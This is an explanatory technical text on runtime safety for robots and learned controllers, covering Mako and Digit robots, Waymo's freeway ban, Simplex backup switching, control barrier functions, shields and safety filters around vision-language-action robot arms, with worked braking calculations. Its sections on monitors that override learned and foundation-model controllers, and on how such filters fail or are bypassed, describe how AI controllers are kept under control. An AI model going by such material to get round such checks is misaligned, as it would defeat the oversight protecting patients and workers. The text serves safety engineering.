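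In a randomised trial of partial knee replacement in Glasgow, published in 2016, Bell and colleagues scanned 120 patients three months after surgery. The slope of the shin-bone implant was within 2° of the plan in 80% of the patients treated with the Mako robot and 22% of those treated with conventional instruments. For rotation, the figures were 48% and 19%. The robot was clearly more accurate, but about half of its implants were still more than 2° off in rotation.

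These results depend only partly on the boundary, because the implant's final position also depends on how well the system located the bone and how the surgeon seated and cemented the implant. As with ROBODOC, an error in locating the bone shifts the boundary by the same amount.

These boundaries now restrain the surgeon's hand, and they could restrain a learned controller in the same way. But they work best in bone, which keeps its shape between the scan and the operation, whereas a gallbladder stretches and shifts when an instrument pulls on it. A boundary for SRT-H, the learned system that clips and cuts around the gallbladder, would have to track the tissue continuously, and the tracking software would need the same scrutiny as the controller.

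### Limits on where a machine may operate

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that in the San Francisco Bay Area, three of the cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the incidents at the construction site involved no collisions or injuries.

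Waymo then paused all freeway driving. It had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

A driverless vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may operate. The freeway ban made that domain smaller without changing how the cars drive. The DMV said that cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. A freeway ban needs only a map and the car's position, whereas a ban on entering construction zones would have depended on the cars' ability to recognise them, which was in doubt.

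The ban rules out many miles that Waymo's cars would have driven safely, but two facts support it. A car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25 mph, so a road worker hit at the higher speed is much less likely to survive. Waymo's strong safety record also comes from a comparison that excludes freeways, so it is weak evidence against the ban. However, the ban only limits the harm from the cars' weakness in construction zones and does not fix it, and the cars still drive on city streets, which have construction zones too.

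A hospital can mark the top of a staircase or the MRI room as forbidden on its delivery robot's map. These limits fail if the robot loses track of its position. A downward-facing sensor that stops the wheels at an edge, or a locked door to the MRI room, works without the map.

### A humanoid that lowers itself

Two-legged robots can fall when they lose power. Agility Robotics, an American company, has put a safety controller on board its Digit robot because an external controller could make the robot fall. An earlier version of Digit couldn't detect people, so it worked behind a plexiglass barrier at a car parts factory. According to Agility's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety, and the company added an external safety controller before it put one on board.

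Agility presented Digit 5 in September 2026 as a robot for work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). When Digit 5 detects someone nearby, it moves out of the way, stops or lowers itself into a seated position. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

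Sitting down reduces the energy a humanoid robot can release by falling. The 68 kg humanoid in the earlier example would release about 530 joules if it fell from a standing position, but about 200 if its centre of mass could drop only another 0.3 m. A stable seated robot also does not need to balance, so it can stay safe without power.

However, lowering the body takes time. If it took 2 s, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 m, so the robot would have to detect them from further away than the delivery robot does. Someone who came round a corner 1.5 m away would reach the robot while it was still lowering its body.

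Agility says proprietary AI algorithms monitor for people. If a learned model decides when the robot sits, the limit is only as dependable as that model, and a video can't show how often the model fails to detect someone. Even a small miss rate matters in a large fleet. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes the company's ambitions on that scale. If 500 robots each met 50 people a day and missed one in 10,000, the fleet would miss two or three people a day.

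### Whether such limits make robots too slow

Fixed limits slow work down. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that factories typically set a robot's speed for the worst collision possible at its workplace, so every cycle takes longer, even when nobody is near. Slowness can also be a safety problem, because it gives people a reason to step in and do the robot's job. Lawyers for Robert Williams's family said that the machine in Flat Rock had been working too slowly.

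The delivery robot would lose little time in a quiet hospital. Suppose it passes 1.1 m from someone standing in a corridor. After subtracting 0.30 m for margins, the separation formula gives a speed limit of about 0.35 m/s. The robot must keep to this limit for roughly 4 m, delaying it by about 7 s. Passing ten people would add a little over a minute, or about 5% to 6% of the 20 to 26 minutes an average Moxi delivery takes. Passing fifty people would add about six minutes, which could make the robot too slow for urgent samples. The hospital could send it at quieter times or along service corridors.

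A long separation distance is more disruptive in a factory where a robot arm works beside the same person all day. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* recommends keeping the distance as short as possible to avoid needless slowing. Better brakes can shorten it. If the delivery robot could brake at 2.5 m/s² instead of 1.5 m/s², its separation distance at full speed would fall from 1.92 m to 1.36 m, but its load would have to withstand the jolt.

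*Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* compares three layouts for fastening collars on an aircraft fuselage: a fenced robot, a robot with fixed sensors around it, and an autonomous robot whose safety zone changes as it works. Some of the fasteners are hard to reach, which is a good reason for people and robots to share the job. With better sensing, a robot could also avoid slowing down for other machines, provided it could reliably distinguish them from people.

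These gains become risky when a learned model provides the sensing. The deep-learning framework locates people in the workspace and raises the robot's speed when they are far enough away. If the network fails to detect someone, the robot speeds up when it should slow down. It is safer to have a conventional safety scanner set the maximum speed and let the network only lower it. This gives up the extra speed. To keep it, a factory would first need evidence that the network meets the integrity level of the safety function it is now part of.

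## Handing over to a simpler backup controller

A fixed speed limit slows the delivery robot even when its planner is driving well. The Simplex architecture interferes less. It leaves an unverified main controller in charge and switches to a simpler, verified backup only when waiting any longer would leave the backup unable to prevent an accident. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to engineers who wanted to try out new control software on safety-critical machines. Researchers now often propose it for machines that rely on neural networks.

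### What the backup can still rescue

The backup controller does much less than the main one, and might only brake, so engineers can verify it. They must also verify the decision module, which chooses which controller's commands reach the motors. The hard part is deciding when to switch. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in. They add that a decision module could be perfectly safe by always choosing the backup, but the machine would get little done.

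No backup can rescue a machine from every situation. If the delivery robot is 0.2 m from a wall at full speed, even perfect braking won't prevent a crash. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues define a recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can keep the machine safe. Let f(s, β(s)) be the state that follows state s when the backup β is in control. The recoverable region R is the largest set that contains no unsafe states and that contains f(s, β(s)) whenever it contains s. If the backup takes over while the machine is in R, the machine therefore stays in R and never reaches an unsafe state.

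At every check, the decision module follows the same steps:

1. Measure the machine's state.
2. If the main controller is in charge, work out every state the machine could reach before the backup took effect, supposing the module waited until the next check to switch.
3. If any of those states lies outside R, switch to the backup now.
4. If the backup is in charge and the machine is well inside R, return control to the main controller.
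5. Otherwise, change nothing.

In step 2, the module can account for every command the main controller might give, without predicting which one. The safety argument then doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so it still holds after the controller is retrained. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. However capable a foundation model is, it keeps its authority over the motors only while the safety conditions hold.

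### Braking for a parked bed

Suppose someone has left a bed across the corridor and the delivery robot's planner fails to recognise it. The backup can brake at 1.5 m/s², and the decision module checks the distance ahead every 0.1 s. If the module waits for the next check, 0.1 s will pass before it switches to the backup and another 0.2 s before the brakes respond. The planner could accelerate the robot at 1.0 m/s² for that full 0.3 s.

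Starting from 1.0 m/s, the robot could reach 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.3 = 1.3 m/s and travel 1.0 × 0.3 + ½ × 1.0 × 0.3² = 0.345 m before braking. It would then need 1.3²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.563 m to stop, for a total of 0.91 m. The module must therefore switch before the gap falls below 0.91 m. It can either switch at the last check where the gap is still at least that large or add enough margin to cover the movement between checks.

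The module switches at the first check that finds a smaller gap. The robot still stops in time because the 0.91 m allows for the 0.1 s between checks.

The earlier figure of 0.53 m assumed that the robot kept a constant speed and began reacting at once. Waiting for the next check adds 0.10 m, and the possible acceleration adds nearly 0.28 m. If a separate controller capped the speed at 1.0 m/s, the switch could wait until the gap was 0.63 m, but without a cap, infrequent checks mean the robot must switch at a much larger gap.

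| Time between checks | Highest speed before braking | Gap at which to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 1.22 m/s | 0.74 m |
| 0.1 s | 1.30 m/s | 0.91 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.70 m/s | 1.91 m |
| 1.0 s | 2.20 m/s | 3.53 m |

In the worst case, these gaps leave the robot just touching the bed, so a designer would add some clearance. Phan and colleagues use 0.2 m for a small simulated rover. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot, the gap must also include the distance the person covers.

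The calculation also depends on the brakes. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical fault can change how a machine moves, so that a Simplex design made for the healthy machine no longer works. If worn brakes slowed the delivery robot at only 1.0 m/s², it could hit the bed at 0.75 m/s after a switch timed for good brakes. A daily braking test would help, and so would a switching threshold based on the worst braking the hospital will accept.

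Few machines have a recoverable region as simple as a braking distance. Nesti and colleagues had to estimate the region for a pendulum that a motor balances upright. They fitted an ellipsoid inside it and calculated an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the ellipsoid's edge. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control when it falls below 0.1. The team tested points on the edge while varying the physical model by 5%. The backup recovered the pendulum from all of them, although sampling can't rule out points where it would fail. A cautious estimate like this one makes the backup intervene more often than necessary, but an optimistic one makes it intervene too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies knowledge of the recoverable region as the main constraint on designing a safe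 switch.

### Returning control to the main controller

In the original design, the backup kept control until a person re-enabled the main controller. Staff would have to re-enable a delivery robot that worked this way every time it came too close to a bed. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a programming framework that returns control automatically, but only in a smaller set of "safer" states, from which no command could make the machine unsafe within two check periods. The main controller then keeps control for at least one period, so the two controllers don't alternate at every check.

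The delivery robot could meet such a condition soon after stopping. By the same calculation as before, it needs a gap of only 0.08 m from a standstill, so a planner that regains control 0.2 m from the bed has room to steer around it. But if the planner still doesn't recognise the bed, the robot will creep forward and stop again. After a few attempts, it should call for help.

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a drone patrolling a simulated city and on real drones. On one circuit, the untrusted controller took 10 s on average but could hit obstacles. The backup alone took 24 s, and the two together took 14 s. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the backup averted 109 potential failures, and the main controllers were in control more than 96% of the time.

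The drone still crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In each case the decision module switched to the backup, but the computer didn't run it soon enough. The safety proof assumed that the backup would run on schedule, which an ordinary operating system does not guarantee. Desai and colleagues believed that a real-time operating system would prevent such crashes, but left that for future work. The test conditions were also easier than those in a hospital, since the obstacles were fixed and known in advance and there was no wind.

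Nesti and colleagues dealt with scheduling by running the neural network and the safety software in separate virtual machines, each with its own share of one chip. They tested this on a wheeled rover in a laboratory corridor. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the backup sent a stop command within 0.1 s. They then simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, and the backup slowed the rover near walls until it reached the end of the course. The design worked on real hardware, but there were too few runs to estimate how often it would fail. The network and the backup also relied on the same laser scanner for distances, so both could miss a glass door.

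### Retraining the planner, or checking the backup's plans

A planner that regains control may repeat the mistake that triggered the handover. To reduce that risk, Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex retrains the planner's neural network while the backup is in control. At each step, the system simulates what the network would have done and penalises any command that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region.

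A simulated rover started from 10,000 random points in a field of 12 obstacles, and the backup had to take over in 456 runs. The retraining during those takeovers made the network safer. In 1,000 test runs without a backup, the retrained network gave an unrecoverable command in 8 runs, down from 100, and the rover reached its target in 970, up from 865. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the results are weaker evidence of how the network would perform in an unfamiliar building.

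Retraining during use also has a drawback that these tests did not measure. The collision guarantee still holds after retraining because it makes no assumptions about the network, but earlier evidence about the planner's other behaviour may no longer apply. After an update that made the delivery robot better at avoiding beds, the hospital would still need to check that it delivered medicines to the right patients.

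Both designs require a verified backup, which can be difficult to build for a complicated machine. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. An unverified backup generates a plan that starts with the main controller's next command and ends in a state the machine can safely stay in indefinitely, such as standing still. The decision module simulates the plan and, if it is safe, stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the machine follows the last plan that passed.

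The tests of Black-Box Simplex used simulated F-16 fighters flying towards one another. With three aircraft, an existing collision-avoidance system let two come within 175 ft, well inside the 500 ft threshold for a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex used the same system as its unverified backup and kept the aircraft at least 1,602 ft apart. It also kept 15 aircraft just over the required 1,500 ft apart. With four aircraft, both methods were safe, but Black-Box Simplex made smaller changes to the planned routes.

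The method requires evidence that the simulation is accurate, instead of proof that the backup is safe. The aircraft tests used a known model of F-16 flight, and the module controlled every aircraft in the simulation. On a ward, the module would also have to allow for where patients and visitors might walk. A short plan that ends with the robot standing still requires the fewest assumptions about where they will go.

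### Automatic pull-ups in fighter aircraft

The best-documented last-moment takeovers are in fighter aircraft, where the main controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's GPS position and projected path with a digital map of the terrain. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, it starts a recovery "at the last instant". The system waits until a conscious, well-oriented pilot would already have reacted, then steers the aircraft clear and returns control (Aviation Today, 2018).

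Auto GCAS saved an F-16 pilot who had lost consciousness, the system's fourth confirmed save according to Jackman (2016) in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* now lists 12 saves involving 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, probably because it predates the latest save.

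*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The F-35 has carried it since 2019.

The saves are good evidence that a simple backup can take over from a far more capable controller at the last moment and then hand control back. A count of saves doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out needless pull-ups and any crashes the system failed to prevent. Avoiding mapped terrain is also easier in one respect than driving through a hospital, because the terrain doesn't move.

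### Fallback in insulin pumps

An artificial pancreas is a pump that adjusts a patient's insulin automatically, using readings from a glucose sensor. It cannot take back a dose, so the most it can do to prevent low blood sugar is stop delivering insulin. When Phan and colleagues applied Neural Simplex to a simulated pump, their backup controller did this. They counted a state as recoverable if the patient's glucose would stay above 4 mmol/L with the pump off. Insulin delivered earlier continues to take effect, so the backup may have to take over while the glucose reading is still normal.

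The team deliberately undertrained the network, and it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it did so in none. But the patient was a simplified mathematical model, so the result is only weak evidence of how safe the method would be for a person.

Switching the pump off is also safe only briefly, because someone with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without insulin. It is a poor response to a failed sensor, since losing the signal does not mean the patient's glucose is low. A pump could instead deliver insulin at a preset rate for a limited time and sound an alarm so that the patient can take over.

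Frequent fallbacks could still make a device tiresome to use, and a patient who stops using its automatic mode loses the protection that mode provides.

### How false stops add up

Suppose the delivery robot's decision module wrongly detects danger in 1 of every 100,000 checks. At ten checks a second, each robot would stop falsely about every 2.8 hours. A hundred robots working 18 hours a day would make about 650 false stops a day. If each stop took one minute to clear, staff would spend nearly 11 hours a day clearing them.

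If the planner came dangerously close to someone once in 1,000 hours, there would be about 360 false stops for every justified one. A porter who assumed every stop was false would be right more than 99% of the time, and could easily learn to clear stops without looking.

False stops can also make driving less safe. *Causal Scene Narration* describes a simulated car controlled by a vision-language-action model.

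One experiment in *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) added an emergency brake that acted whenever a collision seemed less than 2 s away. The car kept stopping unnecessarily and often got stuck. Its driving score fell from 32.5 to 22.0 out of 100, and its score for avoiding traffic violations fell too. Another monitor, a Simplex switch meant to catch wrong turns and a stuck car, never triggered in 96 logged runs. It therefore caused no false stops, but those runs provided no evidence that it would catch a real mistake.

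One remedy is to require two alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, the delivery robot would then stop unnecessarily about once in 32 years. The real improvement would be much smaller, because a smear on the scanner can cause many false alarms in succession. The extra 0.1 s of waiting would also raise the switching gap from 0.91 m to 1.13 m. Waiting for confirmation can be dangerous when harm comes quickly, as it did with the Therac-25.

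Slowing down first is often better. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft that taxis using a neural network to find the centreline in camera images. Its decision module can slow the aircraft as well as halt it. A slower aircraft needs less room to stop, which gives the network time to correct its estimate and avoids some needless stops on the runway. The design also uses satellite positioning, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, so losing one need not stop the aircraft. If the delivery robot slowed to 0.3 m/s, it would need a gap of only 0.26 m, and a brief false alarm might clear before it had to stop.

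Cofer asks whether engineers can make the monitors and backup easier to verify than the network itself. Some monitors also rely on a threshold for the network's confidence. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* cautions that thresholds set by testing are useful evidence but not a formal guarantee.

### Why workers bypass protective devices

Workers sometimes bypass protection that is in their way. Kenji Urada hopped over a robot's fence, and the American die-casting operator avoided an interlocked entrance. Two deaths can't show how common this is, but designers should not assume that staff will leave an inconvenient safety stop alone, particularly if most of its activations are false alarms.

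Locks and passwords make bypassing harder but do not remove the reason people do it. Having the delivery robot resume automatically once the scanner's field has been clear for 5 s could remove much of that reason. At six or seven false stops a day, each robot would lose about half a minute, and nobody would have to attend to it. After contact with a person, the robot should still wait for staff to look underneath.

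Smaller detection zones also prevent false stops, but they protect less. Nesti and colleagues kept their rover's side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor about two metres wide. They judged this acceptable because the network normally drove the rover at no more than 1 m/s. A hospital that made the same choice would need to enforce the speed limit separately from the planner, so that a planner update could not make the robot too fast for its smaller zones.

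Staff also need an approved way to do the jobs that tempt them to disable the scanner. If the delivery robot keeps stopping in a crowded storeroom, a porter could move it at 0.3 m/s by holding down a button, and the robot would stop when the porter let go. The robot should record where and why it stops, so that the hospital can fix a problem such as a doorway that causes twenty false stops a day before someone tapes over the scanner.

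## Correcting commands before they reach the motors

When a backup controller takes over from the delivery robot's planner, the robot brakes even if a slight change of course would have been enough. A safety filter makes only that change by replacing the unsafe command with the closest safe one.

### Staying inside a safe set

A filter that blocks only commands that would cause an immediate collision can act too late, because a robot close to a wall may already be going too fast to stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from a safe set within it. A safe set is forward invariant, meaning that a machine that starts inside it stays inside it under the chosen controller. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any controller could achieve,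 given the limits of the machine's motors and brakes.

For a vehicle driving at speed v towards a wall at distance d, with brakes that slow it at rate a, the viability kernel contains the states in which v ≤ √(2ad). The delivery robot brakes at 1.5 m/s², so with a wall 0.3 m ahead it can travel at no more than 0.95 m/s if it is to stop in time, even if it reacts instantly. At 1.0 m/s it has not yet violated a safety constraint, but it is certain to crash. A backup controller's recoverable region is usually smaller than the viability kernel, because it contains only the states from which one particular manoeuvre can keep the robot safe.

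### Turning distance into a speed limit

Many recent filters use a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays inside a set if h never decreases at the edge. Enforcing that rule only at the edge would let a robot arrive there at full speed and then require it to stop dead. The modern condition applies throughout the set:

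ḣ ≥ −kh.

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and k is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The value of h may fall quickly while the robot is far from the edge, but only slowly near the edge and not at all at it.

Suppose the delivery robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person. If d is the distance between them, h = d − 0.5. When the robot drives straight towards someone who is standing still, d shrinks at the robot's speed v, so ḣ = −v. The condition becomes −v ≥ −k(d − 0.5), or

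v ≤ k(d − 0.5 m).

With k = 1 per second, the robot may drive at 1.0 m/s when it is 1.5 m away and at 0.3 m/s when it is 0.8 m away, and it must stand still at 0.5 m. If it starts 1.5 m away and always drives as fast as the rule allows, its spare distance shrinks from 1.0 m to 0.37 m after one second and 0.14 m after two, but never reaches zero. The rule also corrects small errors. If a nudge leaves the robot 0.4 m from the person, the permitted speed is −0.1 m/s, so the robot backs away.

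The filter picks the permitted command u closest to the planner's command u₀, by minimising ‖u − u₀‖². When the robot is moving straight towards a person, this gives the lower of the planner's speed and the highest permitted speed. In two dimensions, the filter limits only the speed towards the person. If the person is 0.8 m away and the planner commands 1.0 m/s at 60° to the line between them, the robot would approach at 0.5 m/s while moving sideways at 0.87 m/s. The filter cuts the approach speed to 0.3 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot takes a slightly wider path around the person. A robot with ordinary wheels has to turn to follow that path, so its barrier function must also include its heading.

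A larger k lets the robot keep its speed for longer but requires harder braking. A robot driving at the limit must slow at a rate of kv. At 1.0 m/s, that is 1.0 m/s² with k = 1 and 2.0 m/s² with k = 2, which is more than the robot's brakes can deliver. Ames and colleagues handle such limits by choosing an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and setting h to the smallest clearance the robot would have during it. The delivery robot needs 0.53 m to stop from 1.0 m/s, so this kind of barrier would let it hold that speed until it was little more than 1.03 m from the person. The simpler rule with k = 1 would already have slowed it to 0.53 m/s by then.

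### When the person is walking too

If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, d shrinks at v + 1.6, so the permitted speed falls to k(d − 0.5) − 1.6. The table gives the results for k = 1, before any separate cap on the robot's speed.

| Distance | Permitted speed, person standing still | Permitted speed, person approaching at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 m | 2.6 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 2.1 m | 1.6 m/s | 0 |
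| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | −0.6 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 m/s | −1.3 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −1.6 m/s |

A negative speed means the robot must reverse. At 1.5 m it has to reverse at 0.6 m/s, and at 0.5 m it has to reverse as fast as the person walks. If its top reversing speed is 1.0 m/s, it can meet the condition only while the person is at least 1.1 m away. With a wall behind it, it can't reverse at all. The guarantee then fails even though the formula is correct, because no command the robot can carry out satisfies the condition. A second person coming up from behind causes the same problem, since moving away from one means moving towards the other.

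The delivery robot's designers therefore shouldn't guarantee that it will stay 0.5 m from everyone. A more reasonable guarantee is that it will have stopped before anyone reaches it, which is the purpose of a fixed separation distance. Leaving the person's movement out of the formula would be worse than either guarantee, because the filter would let the robot travel at 1.0 m/s when it was 1.5 m from a person and the gap was closing at 2.6 m/s.

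### Reachability, escape plans and shields

Distance to a person is a convenient barrier function for a simple machine, but most machines are more complicated. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes finding a valid barrier function for a complicated machine with limited motors as the method's main difficulty. Engineers have other ways to decide which commands are safe, and each requires different knowledge in advance.

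Reachability analysis calculates the safe set directly. Engineers supply the variables that describe the machine, a model of how commands change them, and a failure set of states the machine must never enter. According to *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), the calculation produces a monitor that measures whether failure has become unavoidable and a best-effort policy for preventing failure. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) sets up the problem as a game in which the controller picks the commands that keep the machine furthest from failure and an imaginary opponent picks the disturbances that bring it closest.

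The engineers also have to decide how strong an opponent to assume. If they assume a person can chase the delivery robot at 1.6 m/s indefinitely, and the robot's top speed is 1.0 m/s, no position is safe. If they assume the person walks at 1.0 m/s at most, the safe set is larger, but the safety guarantee doesn't cover people who walk faster.

The calculation also grows very quickly with the number of variables. If each variable can take 50 values, a wheeled robot described by two coordinates, a heading and a speed has 6.25 million states. An arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, has about 6 × 10²³. Researchers often train neural networks to approximate the answer for machines like the arm, but this brings back a learned component whose errors are hard to bound.

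A predictive filter avoids calculating the whole safe set by always keeping a verified escape plan, as Black-Box Simplex does. In model predictive shielding, the plan is the planner's next command followed by a backup manoeuvre such as braking. If a simulation shows that this plan is unsafe, the backup takes over. The filter needs a backup manoeuvre, a final state where the machine can safely stay, and an accurate model of how the machine moves.

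Kim and colleagues point out that this method can be too cautious, because it tests whether the backup would work, not whether the planner's own course is safe. Suppose the delivery robot is moving at 1.0 m/s and swerving around a bed 0.6 m ahead. After another 0.1 s, it would have 0.5 m left and need 0.53 m to brake in a straight line. The filter therefore stops it, even if the swerve would have cleared the bed. A related method, gatekeeper, also tests switching to the backup at later moments, so it could find that braking after the swerve is safe. But it then has to predict what the planner will do for perhaps a second, which is difficult if the planner reacts to each new camera image.

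Shields built from logical rules suit reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes such a shield as a monitor that is correct by construction and overrides unsafe actions. Engineers write the rules in formal logic and supply a simplified model with a limited number of states. A computer then finds the states from which the machine can obey the rules whatever happens next, and the shield blocks any action that would take the machine out of those states.

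For example, a rule might forbid the delivery robot from running out of charge away from its charger. Suppose each move between rooms uses one unit of charge. If the robot is four rooms from the charger with five units left, the shield blocks it from moving one room farther away, because it would then need five units to return and have only four. With six units, it could go. The learning software can try anything else, so it can explore during training without stranding the robot. However, the shield can fail if its simplified model is wrong. If a blocked corridor doubles the trip home, the robot may run out of charge even though the shield enforced its rule perfectly.

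### Filters around learned robot arms

Since late 2025, several groups have added barrier-function filters to vision-language-action models without retraining the models. The experiments described here all used a model called π0.5 and versions of SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark. In SafeLIBERO, a robot arm does tabletop jobs, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, with another object in the way.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 32 scenes and 1,600 runs, and a filter called AEGIS. At the start of each run, a vision-language model names the object the arm is most likely to hit, and depth cameras locate it. The filter encloses that object and the gripper in virtual ellipsoids and keeps the two apart. It cut the share of runs with a collision from 82.9% to 31.1%. The arm also completed more tasks, partly because it no longer knocked over objects that then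 hid the one it was meant to pick up.

AEGIS protects only the gripper and locates the obstacle only once. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole arm and whatever it is holding, and keeps updating a map of the occupied space. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm and tracks one moving object. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) protects only the gripper but updates the position of every object at each step.

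| Filter | Obstacles | Runs with a collision, without and with the filter | Tasks completed, without and with the filter | Filter's computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Still | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% | 0.36 ms |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Still | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 8.5 ms |
| Agarwal | Moving in five of six conditions | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 2.2 ms |
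| Park and colleagues | Moving | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% | 49 ms |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the studies counted collisions differently and used different hardware. Agarwal, for instance, counted any run in which the object moved more than a millimetre from where it should have been. If only runs in which the robot touched the object are counted, the rate fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. The computing times also cover different work. The 0.36 ms is for correcting a command once AEGIS has the obstacle's position, while most of the 49 ms is spent finding objects in the camera images. Even 49 ms just fits within the 50 ms between commands in Park and colleagues' tests, so delay is not the main obstacle to using these filters.

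Fewer collisions did not always lead to more completed tasks. Wilkinson and colleagues reran AEGIS under their own rules and found collisions in 27.0% of runs, three times as many as with their filter. But robots completed more tasks with AEGIS, and the share completed without a collision was about the same, 54.4% against 52.1%. In one group of tasks, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter lowered the completion rate from 49.5% to 39.0%, often because the learned model kept moving the arm toward an object that the filter stopped it from touching. Hu and colleagues describe another cause of failure. A correction may leave the arm in a position that was rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and the model then behaves erratically.

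A filter with old information can be almost useless. When Park and colleagues gave their filter the obstacle's position only at the start of each run and then moved the obstacle, collisions occurred in 90.5% of runs in one group of tasks, compared with 90.0% without a filter. Updating the positions at every step reduced this to 30.5%. Their filter also has to exempt the object that the arm is supposed to pick up, and it identifies that object from the learned model's attention. If the model mistakenly reaches for a scalpel, the filter may exempt the scalpel, so the filter is not independent of the model.

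The studies also differ in what happens when no safe command exists. Park and colleagues' filter triggers an emergency stop, while Agarwal's carries out the model's original command, even though that command is least trustworthy in this situation. Zhong and colleagues propose a sequence of fallbacks in which the robot stops, backs up to the last position where it had a safe option, looks for a new plan and finally calls a person.

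Tests on real arms are encouraging but small. In Agarwal's tests, the arm touched a hand-carried obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it. Three contacts in 16 runs are consistent with a true contact rate of about 4% to 46%. In Wilkinson and colleagues' test, an arm twice put a banana in a bowl while avoiding a person and a ball that repeatedly got in its way. This shows that the filter can run on real hardware, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

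None of these filters is nearly as dependable as a good protective stop. In Wilkinson and colleagues' runs, the arm collided 76.9% of the time without a filter and 8.8% of the time with one, which suggests that the filter failed on roughly one in nine of the occasions when it was needed. The delivery robot's stop, in the earlier example, failed on fewer than one in 10,000 such occasions.

### Safe moves that lead nowhere

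*Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the basic problem of safety-critical control as actions that seem to break no rule now but lead to a state where disaster is unavoidable. A valid barrier function prevents this for collisions by keeping the machine in states from which it can always avoid one, though the machine may have to stand still forever to do so.

Suppose the delivery robot enters a gap between a row of parked beds and a wall. It never comes too close to anyone, so the filter approves every command. The gap ends at a locked door, and a porter parks another bed behind the robot. Nobody is in danger of a collision, but the robot is trapped and can't deliver the blood it is carrying to the operating theatre.

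*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of move a safe dead end. The move passes a check on the next action but leaves the learned model with no chance of completing the task safely. The definition applies only to that model, so another controller, or a porter pushing the robot, might still get the robot out of the dead end.

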